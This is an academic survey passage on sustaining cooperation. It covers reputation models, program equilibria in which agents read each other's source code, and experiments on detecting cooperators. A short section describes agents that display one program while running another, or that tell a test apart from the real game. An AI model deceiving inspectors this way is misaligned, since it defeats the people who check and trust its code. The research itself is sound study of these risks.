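These calculations assume that once a betrayal becomes known, everyone hears of it. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin study strangers who know much less. Before each meeting, a player sees a few of her partner's past interactions with others, drawn at random from his whole history. Almost everyone is selfish and very patient, so a good record is evidence of how someone behaves rather than of a cooperative disposition. A few committed players follow fixed rules regardless of their interests, such as cooperating half the time.

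In the model of Kreps and colleagues, a small chance of meeting a committed player makes cooperation possible. Here, a few players committed to defecting are enough to make several earlier proposals for sustaining cooperation fail. In one, anyone who meets a defector starts to defect, so a single defection eventually spreads to everybody, and fear of this keeps people cooperating. But if even one person defects regardless, the others will expect the collapse to have begun already.

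Whether cooperation can last depends on the payoffs and on what people see. The table assumes that each player sees at least two past interactions. It keeps the common payoffs except for the payoff from exploiting a cooperator, which is 5, 4.2 or 3.8:

| What a player sees of each past interaction | Cooperation can last if | 5 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the partner did | defecting gains less against a cooperator than against a defector | No | No | Yes |
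| Only whether both cooperated | the gain from cheating a cooperator is less than half the victim's loss | No | Yes | Yes |
| What both players did | the gain from cheating a cooperator is less than half the victim's loss | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the partner did, but only if the other player cooperated | (always) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row shows why a list of someone's acts may not be enough to sustain cooperation. With the common payoffs, defecting adds 2 against a partner who cooperates and 1 against a partner who defects. If observers see only what a player did, either defection does the same harm to her record. She should therefore save her defections for partners with the best records, since they are the most likely to cooperate. Players with good records then become targets for exploitation, and the only stable outcome is for every selfish player to defect.

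Observers lack the context to tell a player who punished a cheat from one who cheated an honest partner, so players harm their own records by punishing. Heller and Mohlin find that this is a weakness of image scoring, a rule Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998, under which people defect against anyone who has recently defected too often.

When exploiting a cooperator pays only 3.8, defecting adds 0.8 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so players prefer to defect against those with bad records. Cooperation can then last in essentially one way: players cooperate if they see no defections in a partner's record, sometimes defect if they see exactly one, and always defect if they see two or more. If everyone forgave a single defection, a player could cheat so rarely that hardly anyone would see two. But if everyone punished it, each defection would cause more than one further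 defection, and distrust would spread.

*Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) also finds that records of a player's own acts can support cooperation when players give up less by cooperating with a cooperator than with a defector. Cooperation can become easier to sustain when exploited cooperators lose more. If an exploited cooperator got −5 instead of 0, defecting would raise a player's payoff by 6 against a defector but by only 2 against a cooperator. All four kinds of observation would then support cooperation, even with a payoff of 5 for exploitation.

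Sometimes observers learn only that an interaction went wrong, as when two traders accuse each other of cheating. A betrayal then damages the victim's record as well as the cheat's. With the common payoffs, the cheat gains 2 from the betrayal and loses 3 each time a later partner defects against him in response. Deterring him therefore takes an average of at least two-thirds of a defection per betrayal. The victim faces just as many, so each betrayal leads to at least 1.33 further defections, and distrust spreads. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 4.2 instead of 5, the total can be as low as 0.8, and distrust then dies out.

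An observer who sees what both players did won't blame the victim of a defection, but can still confuse cheats with punishers. A player who defected against a cooperator may have been punishing him for something in his record that the observer can't see. With the common payoffs, deterrence requires so much punishment that this is the more likely explanation. Mutual defection is then a worse sign than defection against a cooperator, because it usually involves a committed player. People therefore respond to it more harshly, which discourages players from defecting against likely defectors and leaves cooperation unstable.

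The last kind of observation supports cooperation because it hides what a player did to defectors. She can defect against a likely cheat without harming her record, so she has no reason to turn on honest partners instead. Cooperation can then last in any prisoner's dilemma, although constant defection can too, as it can with every kind of observation. Heller and Mohlin assume that players respond only to what they see of their partner. Their only result for players who can also consider their own past is that full cooperation fails when observers see only the partner's acts and defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector.

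### Records that people can erase

Unlike Heller and Mohlin's players, the firm in Pei's *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) can tamper with its record, for example by bribing customers to delete bad reviews. An honest firm always supplies good quality and never erases anything. An opportunistic firm chooses its quality, and erasing a bad review costs it less than supplying good quality. Customers see the remaining reviews but don't know how many were erased or how old the firm is.

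Because a cheat erases its bad reviews, an honest firm can distinguish itself only by the length of its good record. If firms last a long time, customers expect an honest one to have a very long record, so they distrust firms with short records, and trust grows slowly. But an opportunistic firm can easily keep its current standing by erasing bad reviews, so it supplies good quality only if trust grows quickly. Pei proves that, as a result, a firm with a long enough life expectancy earns on average little more than it would if nobody trusted it, even if only a small fraction of firms are opportunistic. Easy concealment helps a cheat when customers take good records at face value, but once customers allow for it, building a good reputation loses most of its value, including for honest firms.

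In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) finds a similar problem when everyone in a large population can erase records. A player who defects can erase the evidence and keep the record he had, so others can't punish him. They can only reward him for cooperating, and once he has the best possible record they have no reward left to give. Players who live long enough therefore defect almost all the time, however patient they are.

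When lifespans are of medium length, some cooperation can survive under payoffs similar to the common ones. In Pei's model, juniors have never cooperated and seniors have cooperated at least once. Juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other. Seniors defect against everyone, so a record of cooperation identifies people who will defect. A junior who cooperates with a senior gets 0 instead of 1, but she becomes a senior and can then exploit juniors for 5. If people live too long, there are too many seniors and too few juniors to exploit, so becoming a senior isn't worth it.

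## Models of agents that can read each other's source code

A record can mislead because it is only evidence of how someone will act. Suppose instead that each stamp collector writes a program to make the decision and sends the other its source code. The program is then a disposition that the other collector can read in full, as in Gauthier's case of full transparency.

In a program game, each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then cooperates or defects, and the players get the usual payoffs. A program that never finishes needs a default move, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests defection. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gave the central definition, which is that a set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player can gain by submitting a different program.

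### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's example is a program that compares its own text with the partner's. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a partner that defects, so she gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, even though the players meet only once.

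The program also avoids the circularity that troubled Gauthier's critics, because it only checks whether two files match and doesn't have to predict its partner's move.

If one player makes a harmless change to her code, such as adding a space, the two programs defect against each other even though they still follow the same rule. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A player could give her program a list of other acceptable programs, but she would have to find and judge them all beforehand.

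### Cooperating after finding a proof

Barasz and colleagues propose a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

A defector can't exploit FairBot, because a sound proof system proves only true statements and so can't prove that a defecting partner will cooperate. FairBot's only possible mistake is to defect against an honest partner whose cooperation it fails to prove.

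When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it. Despite this circularity, both find a proof and cooperate, because of a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Löb's theorem concerns statements that would be true if they were provable. If a proof system can prove that a statement has this property, then it can prove the statement itself. This is less trivial than it sounds, because a proof system generally can't prove that everything it proves is true.

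If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each program would find that the other was going to cooperate, and so would cooperate. We can prove this from the code, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof that both cooperate.

The argument behind the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Call it S: "If S has a proof, both programs cooperate."

1. Suppose S has a proof. Checking that proof gives a second proof, of the fact that S has a proof.
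2. S and that fact together imply that both programs cooperate, so there is a proof that they cooperate.
3. Each program finds this proof and cooperates.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is exactly what S says, so they are a proof of S.
5. S therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

The proof system can carry out all of this reasoning itself, so the programs don't need a person to supply the conclusion. Two FairBots can also cooperate when they are written in different programming languages.

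Barasz and colleagues think FairBot is too generous in cooperating with a program that always cooperates, since it gets a payoff of 3 when it could get 5 by defecting. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it and would defect against a defector. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, but defects against unconditional cooperators. This could help keep cooperation stable by stopping unconditional cooperators from spreading among conditional ones.

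### Surprises when proofs have a maximum length

Real programs can't search for proofs forever. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study programs that stop after checking every proof up to a certain length. They show that FairBot still cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough. When they asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict the result, around 95% expected the search to fail and the programs to defect.

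A more lenient program cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. It defects against its own copy, even though it seems friendlier than FairBot. A proof that both programs defect would make them both defect, so Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot would exploit the lenient program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved this for a specific proof system. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code produces the lenient program. The proof system treats the two words alike, so swapping them turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves when they meet. No program can exploit FairBot, so FairBot must be the one that defects.

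With a high enough limit on proof length, the payoffs to the program in each row are these:

| | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against FairBot | Against the lenient program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Lenient program** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Always cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Always defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Critch and colleagues argue that lenient institutions should adopt stricter policies before they open their rules to each other. Two such institutions may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection.

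Even specialists can misjudge these programs. Critch and colleagues describe one that defects if it can prove that its cooperation implies its partner's defection, and they state that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. But Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a high enough limit, it defects against everyone. In logic, "if I cooperate, you defect" is true whenever the program defects. A proof of the statement would make the program defect, which would make the statement true, so a proof exists, again by Löb's theorem.

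PrudentBot is harder to adapt to proofs of limited length. To establish that a FairBot would defect against a defector, it has to prove that the FairBot's search would fail, and that proof may be longer than any the search covers. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a version of PrudentBot exists, but whether it cooperates with a copy of itself depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

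FairBot also cooperates only when it can prove that the other program will cooperate. It may therefore defect against a program that would have cooperated but whose code is too complicated to analyse. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove much about what a large neural network will do.

### Running the partner's program

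A program can also find out what its partner will do by running the partner's code. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this problem by having the program cooperate with a small probability *ε* without simulating its partner. Otherwise, the program simulates its partner and copies the simulated move.

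Two such programs always cooperate with each other, because the chain of simulations ends when a simulated program cooperates outright, and each program above it copies that move. If *ε* is 5%, the chain contains 19 simulations on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, except that it copies the opponent's move in a simulation instead of its move in the previous round.

Unlike FairBot, this program occasionally cooperates with a defector. The defector averages 1 + 4*ε*, or 1.2 when *ε* is 5%, much less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. With the common payoffs, no other program does better against this one as long as *ε* is at most one third.

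With three players, each program has two others to simulate, so the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when every chain of simulations stops.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which only one player can simulate the other and must pay to do so. In their example, a saver can let a company's software manage her $100,000. If the software is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000. If not, the company takes her savings and the profit. For $7,000, she can first simulate the software to see what it will do.

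In one equilibrium, the company supplies dishonest software 7% of the time. The saver tests the software five times in six and otherwise trusts it without testing. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. If the test cost $1,000, she would test just as often, but the company would cheat only 1% of the time. As in Fearon's model of mimicry, cheaper checks reduce cheating. But in another equilibrium, the company usually cheats and the saver leaves her money in the bank.

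Being easy to predict can also prevent cooperation. Kovařík and colleagues imagine two people who could start a business together, after which one of them will protect the profits with a password. If her partner can easily simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to start the business, so both miss out on the profits.

### When programs see only part of each other

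*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, replaces the partner's code with one number that measures how different the two programs are. In its simplest example, each player chooses a threshold, and her program cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the distance between the two players' thresholds plus random noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

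If both players choose a threshold of 1, their programs always cooperate. If one player lowers hers to 0.9, her program cooperates 80% of the time, because its threshold is stricter and its partner is less similar to it. The partner's program cooperates 90% of the time. With the paper's example payoff of 4 for exploiting a cooperator, this change lowers her average from 3 to 2.9, so full cooperation is an equilibrium. With the common payoff of 5, it raises her average to 3.08. The highest threshold that both players can keep is then two-thirds, at which both programs cooperate two-thirds of the time and each player averages about 2.56.

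A noisy score can therefore support a good deal of cooperation, but only if a player can't become more selfish without also looking less similar. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If players can always replace their program with one that makes a different move but looks the same to the partner, the only outcomes in which each player submits a single program and neither gains by changing it are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a program on sample partners doesn't help if the program can distinguish a test from the real game.

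Duclaux and colleagues also calculated how cooperation among eight programs changes as they get more information about each other. In one set of calculations, a program cooperated only if there was at least an 80% chance that its partner was one it would cooperate with under full visibility. When signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the partner's identity, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full visibility to cooperate. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs chosen, and the calculations assume one answer to the open problem about proof length.

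### What full visibility leaves unsettled

Programs that always defect are still an equilibrium when everyone can read them. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could get by choosing their moves independently, as long as each gets at least what she can guarantee herself. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, that guaranteed amount is 1. In one such equilibrium, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates a third of the time. The first gets 1 on average, the same as under mutual defection, and the second gets 4.33.

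A readable agent can therefore face pressure to make concessions. Suppose one player is known to have submitted a program that cooperates 40% of the time with partners that always cooperate, and defects against all others. If the second player submits a program that always cooperates, she gets 1.2 and the first player gets 4.2. If she refuses, she gets 1. The demand works because the first program can check that hers always cooperates. She could protect herself by becoming known for refusing unequal terms, like Parfit's threat-ignorer. But if both players submit the demanding program, both get 1.

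Barasz and colleagues note that a program can reward or punish any feature of its partner's code, however arbitrary. So no program can do best against every partner, because some partner could cooperate with every program except that one.

The evolutionary evidence is more encouraging. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations with full visibility, every population of the eight programs reached full cooperation. About 96% did under the opposite assumption about the open problem. FairBot usually survived alongside programs that others could exploit, including unconditional cooperators. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the common payoffs to study language models in such games.

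### Is the displayed code the code that runs?

All these results assume that the code a player shows is the code that will act for her. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code one of the most artificial parts of their model. Kovařík and colleagues warn that a player could show fake code or change the real code after sharing it. A player may also have good reasons not to share her code, such as protecting her privacy or trade secrets.

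A defector who displays FairBot's code and runs something else is a mimic. FairBot's proof would be valid for the displayed code but wouldn't apply to the program actually running. As when a person fakes a sign of cooperativeness, the deception benefits the defector if it goes unnoticed more than half the time.

Tennenholtz's players avoid this problem by submitting their programs to a shared computer that both compares and runs them, so neither player can switch programs after the comparison. But the computer only chooses the moves, and someone still has to carry them out. The stamp collectors would need to trust whoever runs the computer, and they would need a way to ensure that a stamp goes in the envelope when the chosen move is to cooperate.

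## Experiments on whether people can tell who will cooperate

People can't inspect another person's disposition to cooperate directly, so they have to judge it from what she says, how she looks and how she behaves. To measure how well people do this, psychologists and economists have had strangers play a prisoner's dilemma for money and asked someone to predict each player's choice.

### Predictions after a conversation

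Robert Frank tested his own theory in an experiment with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993). The 99 participants talked for 30 minutes in groups of three strangers, knowing that each of them would then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. Each player got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. Anyone who meant to defect therefore had a reason to seem cooperative.

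Each player predicted what both partners would do, which gave 198 predictions. Players were right 76% of the time. They would have been right 65% of the time by chance, given how often they predicted cooperation and how often people cooperated. But a player who always predicted cooperation would have been right 74% of the time, because that is how often people cooperated. The predictions of defection are better evidence that players could tell what their partners would do. When a player predicted that a partner would defect, the partner did so 57% of the time, compared with an overall defection rate of 26%.

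The odds ratio measures how well judges recognize who will cooperate, without rewarding a judge who always predicts the more common choice. It divides the odds that judges predict cooperation for people who go on to cooperate by the odds that they predict it for people who go on to defect. In the 1993 experiment, players predicted cooperation 130 times and defection 16 times for partners who cooperated, which is odds of 8.1 to 1. For partners who defected, they predicted cooperation 31 times and defection 21 times, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The odds ratio is therefore 5.5. If predictions had no connection with choices, it would be 1.

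Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with two replications by other researchers, Brosig (2002) and Reed and colleagues (2012), and with three new studies of their own. In all six, students learned the rules of the game, talked to their partners, then played and made predictions. These are the results for the four sets of data that Sparks and colleagues analysed directly, with the range of values reasonably compatible with each (the 95% confidence interval):

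| Study | Talk before the game | Predictions | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 10 minutes in pairs | 394 | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 25 minutes in groups of three or four | 168 | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 30 minutes in groups of three | 167 | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 10 to 20 minutes in groups of two or three | 283 | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |

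The pooled odds ratio for all six studies is 2.19, with a confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. People can therefore predict better than chance whether a stranger will cooperate, even when the stranger has a reason to mislead them. But they are not very accurate. This odds ratio means that about 60% of predictions are right, if half of all partners cooperate and judges are equally accurate about cooperators and defectors.

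The results also differ much more than chance would explain, so 2.19 is an average over different conditions, not a fixed human ability. Sparks and colleagues suggest that accuracy may be lower in larger groups, since study 1 had the largest groups and found no sign of recognition. In study 3, which had the highest odds ratio of their three studies, players learned afterwards what their partners had chosen. Excluding that study lowers the pooled figure from 2.19 to 1.99.

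People can also predict a partner's choice correctly without recognising a disposition. Suppose one pair gets on well and both players decide to cooperate, while the players in another pair dislike each other and both decide to defect. All four will be right if they expect their partner to do what they are doing themselves, although nobody has detected anything that was there before the conversation. Judges who only watch the conversation can't succeed this way unless they can tell how well the pair is getting on.

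### Small talk before an unannounced game

*Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) tested both participants in a conversation and people who watched it on video. In the experiment, 105 students talked in groups of three for ten minutes without being told that a game would follow. Each student then received $3 for each partner and could either keep it or transfer it, in which case the partner got double. Students transferred the money 66% of the time. They then guessed whether each partner had transferred money to them and to the third member of the group, and earned $1 for each correct guess. Two other groups of students guessed after watching a video of the conversation. Only one of these groups knew about the game before watching.

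| Judges | Guesses | Correct | Correct by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners, about choices affecting them | 206 | 109 | 108.1 |
| Partners, about choices affecting the third student | 206 | 112 | 116.5 |
| Viewers who didn't know about the game | 409 | 228 | 210.4 |
| Viewers who knew about the game | 411 | 213 | 206.6 |

Only the viewers who didn't know about the game came close to beating chance by a statistically significant margin (*p* = 0.06).

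More than 90% of the students treated both partners the same way, so erratic behavior doesn't explain why their partners failed to detect their tendencies. But 87% of the guesses about a partner's choice matched what the guesser had just done to that partner. Students who had kept the money mostly assumed that their partner had kept it too. Manson and colleagues note that students chose before they guessed, so some may have been justifying their choice. In Reed and colleagues' experiment, players made their predictions first.

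Six judges guessed each choice, and their guesses also matched one another no more often than they would have by chance. This is a problem for any theory in which cooperators display a conspicuous sign, because observers should agree about who has the sign even if some who have it are mimics.

Manson and colleagues also tested whether certain gestures predicted who would keep the money. DeSteno and colleagues had reported that people who often crossed their arms, leaned back and touched their hands and face gave less in a similar game, and that people expected less generosity from a robot when it made these gestures. In Manson and colleagues' recordings, students who often made the gestures were no more likely than others to keep the money, and judges didn't expect them to be.

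### Video calls and photographs

Toronto Metropolitan University's *Can we judge cooperativeness over Zoom?* describes two experiments in which strangers talked briefly, either in person or by video call, and then predicted how cooperative their partner would be. Those who met in person predicted much more accurately than those on video calls, who did no better than chance. Software that corrected eye contact on the calls made no noticeable difference.

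Photographs also remove speech and movement. Several earlier studies had reported that people could pick out trustworthy strangers from photographs about 55% of the time, against 50% by guessing. In *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) object that many of these studies used the same set of photographs. Some studies had selected the faces that earlier judges had most often judged correctly.

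Jaeger and colleagues photographed 31 people who had played a trust game. In this game, one player can send 10 Swiss francs to another, the experimenter triples the money, and the second player decides how much to return. Other participants then saw the photographs and decided whom to trust. The 56 who saw unaltered faces earned an average of 257 francs over 31 rounds. They would have earned 260 by trusting at random. They would have earned 310 by never trusting anyone, because the people in the photographs returned less than 7 francs on average.

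Faces did influence these decisions, even though they did not help participants judge whom to trust. Another 75 participants saw versions of the faces that software had altered slightly to look more or less trustworthy, and the odds that they would trust someone were 2.7 times as high when they saw the more trustworthy-looking version. In a second study, Jaeger and colleagues paid 266 people for accurate predictions and again found no connection between the predictions and what the people in the photographs had done.

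A null result may only mean that a study was too small to find an effect. Jaeger and colleagues therefore compared how well models with and without recognition fitted the data. In the first study, the data were about 34 times more likely under the model without recognition. The main weakness is that all the judgments in both studies concerned the same 31 faces.

Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024), in *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*, came to a similar conclusion using the prisoner's dilemma. They showed 300 people 20 photographs each, told them that half of those pictured had cooperated, and paid them for correct guesses. The guesses were right 50.8% of the time (confidence interval 49.6% to 52%), so any ability to read these faces was tiny. People recognised 53.7% of the cooperators but only 47.9% of the defectors, mostly because they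 guessed "cooperator" slightly more often than "defector". The odds of a "cooperator" guess were about 1.07 times as high for cooperators as for defectors.

*Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo and colleagues, 2021), a broader meta-analysis, was a little more favourable. It found a correlation of 0.14 between how trustworthy people look and how trustworthy they are, which means that looks account for about 2% of the variation in trustworthiness. A separate analysis of whether individual judges beat chance gave 0.27. However, this analysis covered several kinds of untrustworthiness, and the effects were stronger for aggressiveness and sexual infidelity than for honesty or returning money. Foo and colleagues concluded that such modest accuracy is unlikely to be of practical use. Over and Cook likewise describe first impressions from faces as "rarely accurate", although these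 impressions affect hiring, criminal sentencing and elections.

Many studies report that one group is easier to judge than another, but they disagree about which group. Tognetti and colleagues found accuracy for men's faces in uncropped photographs. Bonnefon and colleagues found that accuracy was higher for women's faces and appeared only in photographs cropped to hide the hair. In Manson and colleagues' study, viewers who didn't know about the game were accurate about the opposite sex. Lohse and colleagues found that people recognised male cooperators better when asked to answer within five seconds. Jaeger and colleagues looked for effects of sex and cropping and found neither. A researcher who checks many subgroups will find above-chance accuracy in some of them by luck, which probably explains at least some of these results.

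### Why the results differ

How much judges can see and hear explains much of the pattern. Bonnefon, Hopfensitz and De Neys reviewed experiments with economic games in *Can We Detect Cooperators by Looking at Their Face?* and found that people are slightly but significantly accurate after meeting someone or watching a video clip, but have more difficulty with pictures. Lohse and colleagues note that judges have beaten chance even with silent clips. The failure on video calls is therefore puzzling, because calls also provide sound.

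People have also done better with photographs taken as a player makes her choice than with ordinary portraits, although the evidence is mixed. A fleeting expression may therefore be more informative than the shape of a face. That would fit Frank's theory, which is about the visible effects of emotions. The people photographed for both Jaeger's and Lohse's studies kept a neutral expression, so those studies are strong evidence that people can't read character from facial features, but only weak evidence against Frank's theory.

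The clearest successes in predicting cooperation come from games that people know about in advance, even though someone who knows she will soon have a chance to cheat has a reason to hide her intentions and so ought to be harder to read. One likely reason is that her partners also know what to look for and can ask her what she will do. Reed and colleagues, for example, found that people who smiled while promising to cooperate were more likely to do so than people who showed contempt. Manson and colleagues argue that this kind of talk turns detecting defectors into a different task, detecting lies.

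An announced game also gives people time to form an intention, whereas someone making small talk without knowing about the game can reveal only her general character. Accuracy in announced games may therefore reflect present intentions more than the lasting dispositions that Gauthier's argument depends on. Manson and colleagues do mention two experiments with unannounced games in which participants had some success at prediction. In one, by DeSteno and colleagues, strangers who talked in person predicted each other better than strangers who chatted online. In the other, by Kikuchi and colleagues, only participants who were generally trusting made accurate predictions.

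Like previous researchers, Sparks and colleagues excluded predictions about anyone who openly said they would defect. In every known case, the partner believed this and predicted correctly. Including these cases would raise the odds ratio, so excluding them can't explain why announced games gave better results than small talk. The exclusions also make the pooled figure more relevant to mimicry, where the problem is to pick out defectors among people who say they will cooperate or say nothing.

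Faces, voices and words may contain more information about whether someone will cooperate than people use. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2023), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, compared people's predictions of game-show contestants' choices with those of an algorithm that used all three. Given a random defector and a random cooperator, the algorithm would rate the defector as more likely to defect 71% of the time, compared with 54% for people.

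### Are skilled deceivers harder to read?

These judges had to predict the choices of people who were mostly students, few of whom probably had much practice at fraud. If practised deceivers are harder to read, the experiments overstate how well people would predict their choices.

Manson and colleagues had students fill in a questionnaire that measured, among other things, callousness and a readiness to manipulate others. Partners were more likely to expect cooperation from students who scored high on these traits, after the researchers allowed for the partners' tendency to expect others to do what they had done themselves. But high scorers were especially likely to keep the money when their partner had interrupted them often or when the two had found nothing in common. Manson and colleagues suggest that such people come across as charming. The evidence is weak, because the effect was only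 just statistically significant and was not significant in an analysis that included gestures and fewer students.

*Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, by Misha Myagkov and John Orbell, reports experiments that found a stronger effect. In each session, fourteen students sat in full view of one another, divided into two teams. They first played five games with unidentified partners from the other team, which showed how cooperative each student was. Members of one team could then choose partners from the other. If they could recognise cooperators, they should have chosen the cooperative students more often.

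Students who had never cooperated were the most popular partners. In one series of experiments, 23% of the most cooperative students went unchosen, compared with 7% of those who had never cooperated. In a second series, the figures were 21% and 8%. When students bid for partners in an auction, they also tended to bid more for the defectors. Myagkov and Orbell had expected students to choose no better than at random, and ran the second series because the first result surprised them. They conclude that the defectors were better at manipulating others than the others were at seeing through them.

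Some defectors could instead have been popular because of their looks, without deceiving anyone. Lohse and colleagues cite research in which people expected attractive players to be more cooperative, and other research in which players with more symmetrical faces, which are linked to attractiveness, cooperated less. The highly cooperative group was also small, with 13 of the 132 students in the first series and 14 of the 102 in the second. Whatever the cause, judgments like these would be worse for cooperators than choosing partners at random.

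### Is this accurate enough for Gauthier's argument?

Gauthier's condition depends on *p*/*q*, where *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* is the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one. With the common payoffs, *p*/*q* must exceed 2.5 if half the population is constrained. The following calculation, which isn't from any of the studies, estimates how close people's accuracy would bring *p*/*q* to that threshold.

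Suppose that a constrained maximiser accepts another as a partner with probability *h* and accepts a straightforward maximiser with probability *f*. As in the earlier calculation of how accurate recognition must be, *p* is then *h*² if two partners' judgments are independent, and *q* is *f*. The odds ratio, written here as Ω, links *h* and *f*:

Ω = [*h*/(1 − *h*)] ÷ [*f*/(1 − *f*)].

Solving for *f* and dividing gives

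*p*/*q* = Ω*h* − (Ω − 1)*h*².

A cautious judge accepts few people of either type, and a trusting judge accepts many. At the pooled odds ratio of 2.19, the results are these:

| Constrained partners accepted (*h*) | Straightforward partners accepted (*q*) | Both constrained partners accept (*p*) | *p*/*q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 84% | 85% | 1.01 |
| 70% | 52% | 49% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 31% | 25% | 0.80 |
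| 30% | 16% | 9% | 0.55 |

Judges can reach at most about 1.0 at any level of caution, far short of 2.5. More caution keeps out some cheats, but it reduces cooperation between honest partners faster, because either one can wrongly reject the other.

For any odds ratio Ω of 2 or more, the highest possible *p*/*q* is Ω²/[4(Ω − 1)]. This maximum is 1.24 for an odds ratio of 3.57, the upper end of the confidence interval, and 1.68 for the 5.5 from the 1993 experiment. Reaching the threshold of 2.5 would require an odds ratio of about 8.9. If nearly everyone were constrained, the threshold would fall to 2, but reaching it would still require an odds ratio of about 6.8.

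The independence assumption may make the result look somewhat worse than it is, because two people who have just talked may well form the same impression of how things went. If constrained partners always both accepted or both rejected each other, *p* would equal *h*, and *p*/*q* could approach 2.19 when judges were extremely cautious. That ratio would still be too low for an evenly mixed population, but it could be enough where nearly everyone was constrained.

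A more serious limit is that Gauthier's formula leaves out cases in which one constrained maximiser exploits another by mistake. If these cases are included and judgments are independent, constrained maximisers can still do better than straightforward ones in an evenly mixed population at an odds ratio of 2.19, but only if they accept fewer than about 29% of their own kind. If they accept 20%, a constrained maximiser averages 1.23 and a straightforward one 1.20, but two constrained maximisers cooperate with each other in only 4% of their meetings.

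Real judges are also much less cautious than this, and Sparks and colleagues found that they tend to predict cooperation too often. In the 1993 experiment, players expected cooperation from 89% of the partners who cooperated and 60% of those who defected. If constrained maximisers accepted partners at those rates in an evenly mixed population, they would average about 1.6 and straightforward maximisers about 2.2, even with accidents included.

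The calculation also treats everyone who defected as a straightforward maximiser. Some of them were probably conditional cooperators who expected their partner to defect, so the odds ratio for recognising types could be higher or lower than the one for predicting choices. The odds ratio could also be higher among people who know each other well, but the evidence is slight and inconsistent. The few acquainted players in Brosig's experiment predicted each other's choices perfectly, while acquainted players in Sparks and colleagues' first study were right 70% of the time, below the 74.5% expected by chance.

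Gauthier's formula assumes that people meet at random. Someone who can choose among several partners only has to pick the most promising one, and so could gain more from the same modest accuracy.

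## Experiments on who gains when people can choose partners or build reputations

People who can't tell cooperators from defectors may still avoid many defectors if everyone is free not to play. Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social-Welfare, Cooperators Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, found that this freedom raised total earnings and helped those who intended to cooperate. These people benefited because they were more willing to play, not because they recognised defectors. They were probably more willing because they expected others to be like themselves.

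### Why the option not to play helps cooperators

Suppose that half of the population intends to cooperate, and that if either player declines, both get 2. An intending cooperator thinks that 80% of people will cooperate, so she expects 2.4 from playing and agrees to play. An intending defector thinks that only 20% will cooperate. He expects 1.8 and declines. Both are wrong about the population, but their mistakes protect the cooperators:

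| | Average payoff if everyone must play | Average payoff if players can decline |
|---|---|---|
| **Intending cooperator** | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| **Intending defector** | 3 | 2 |

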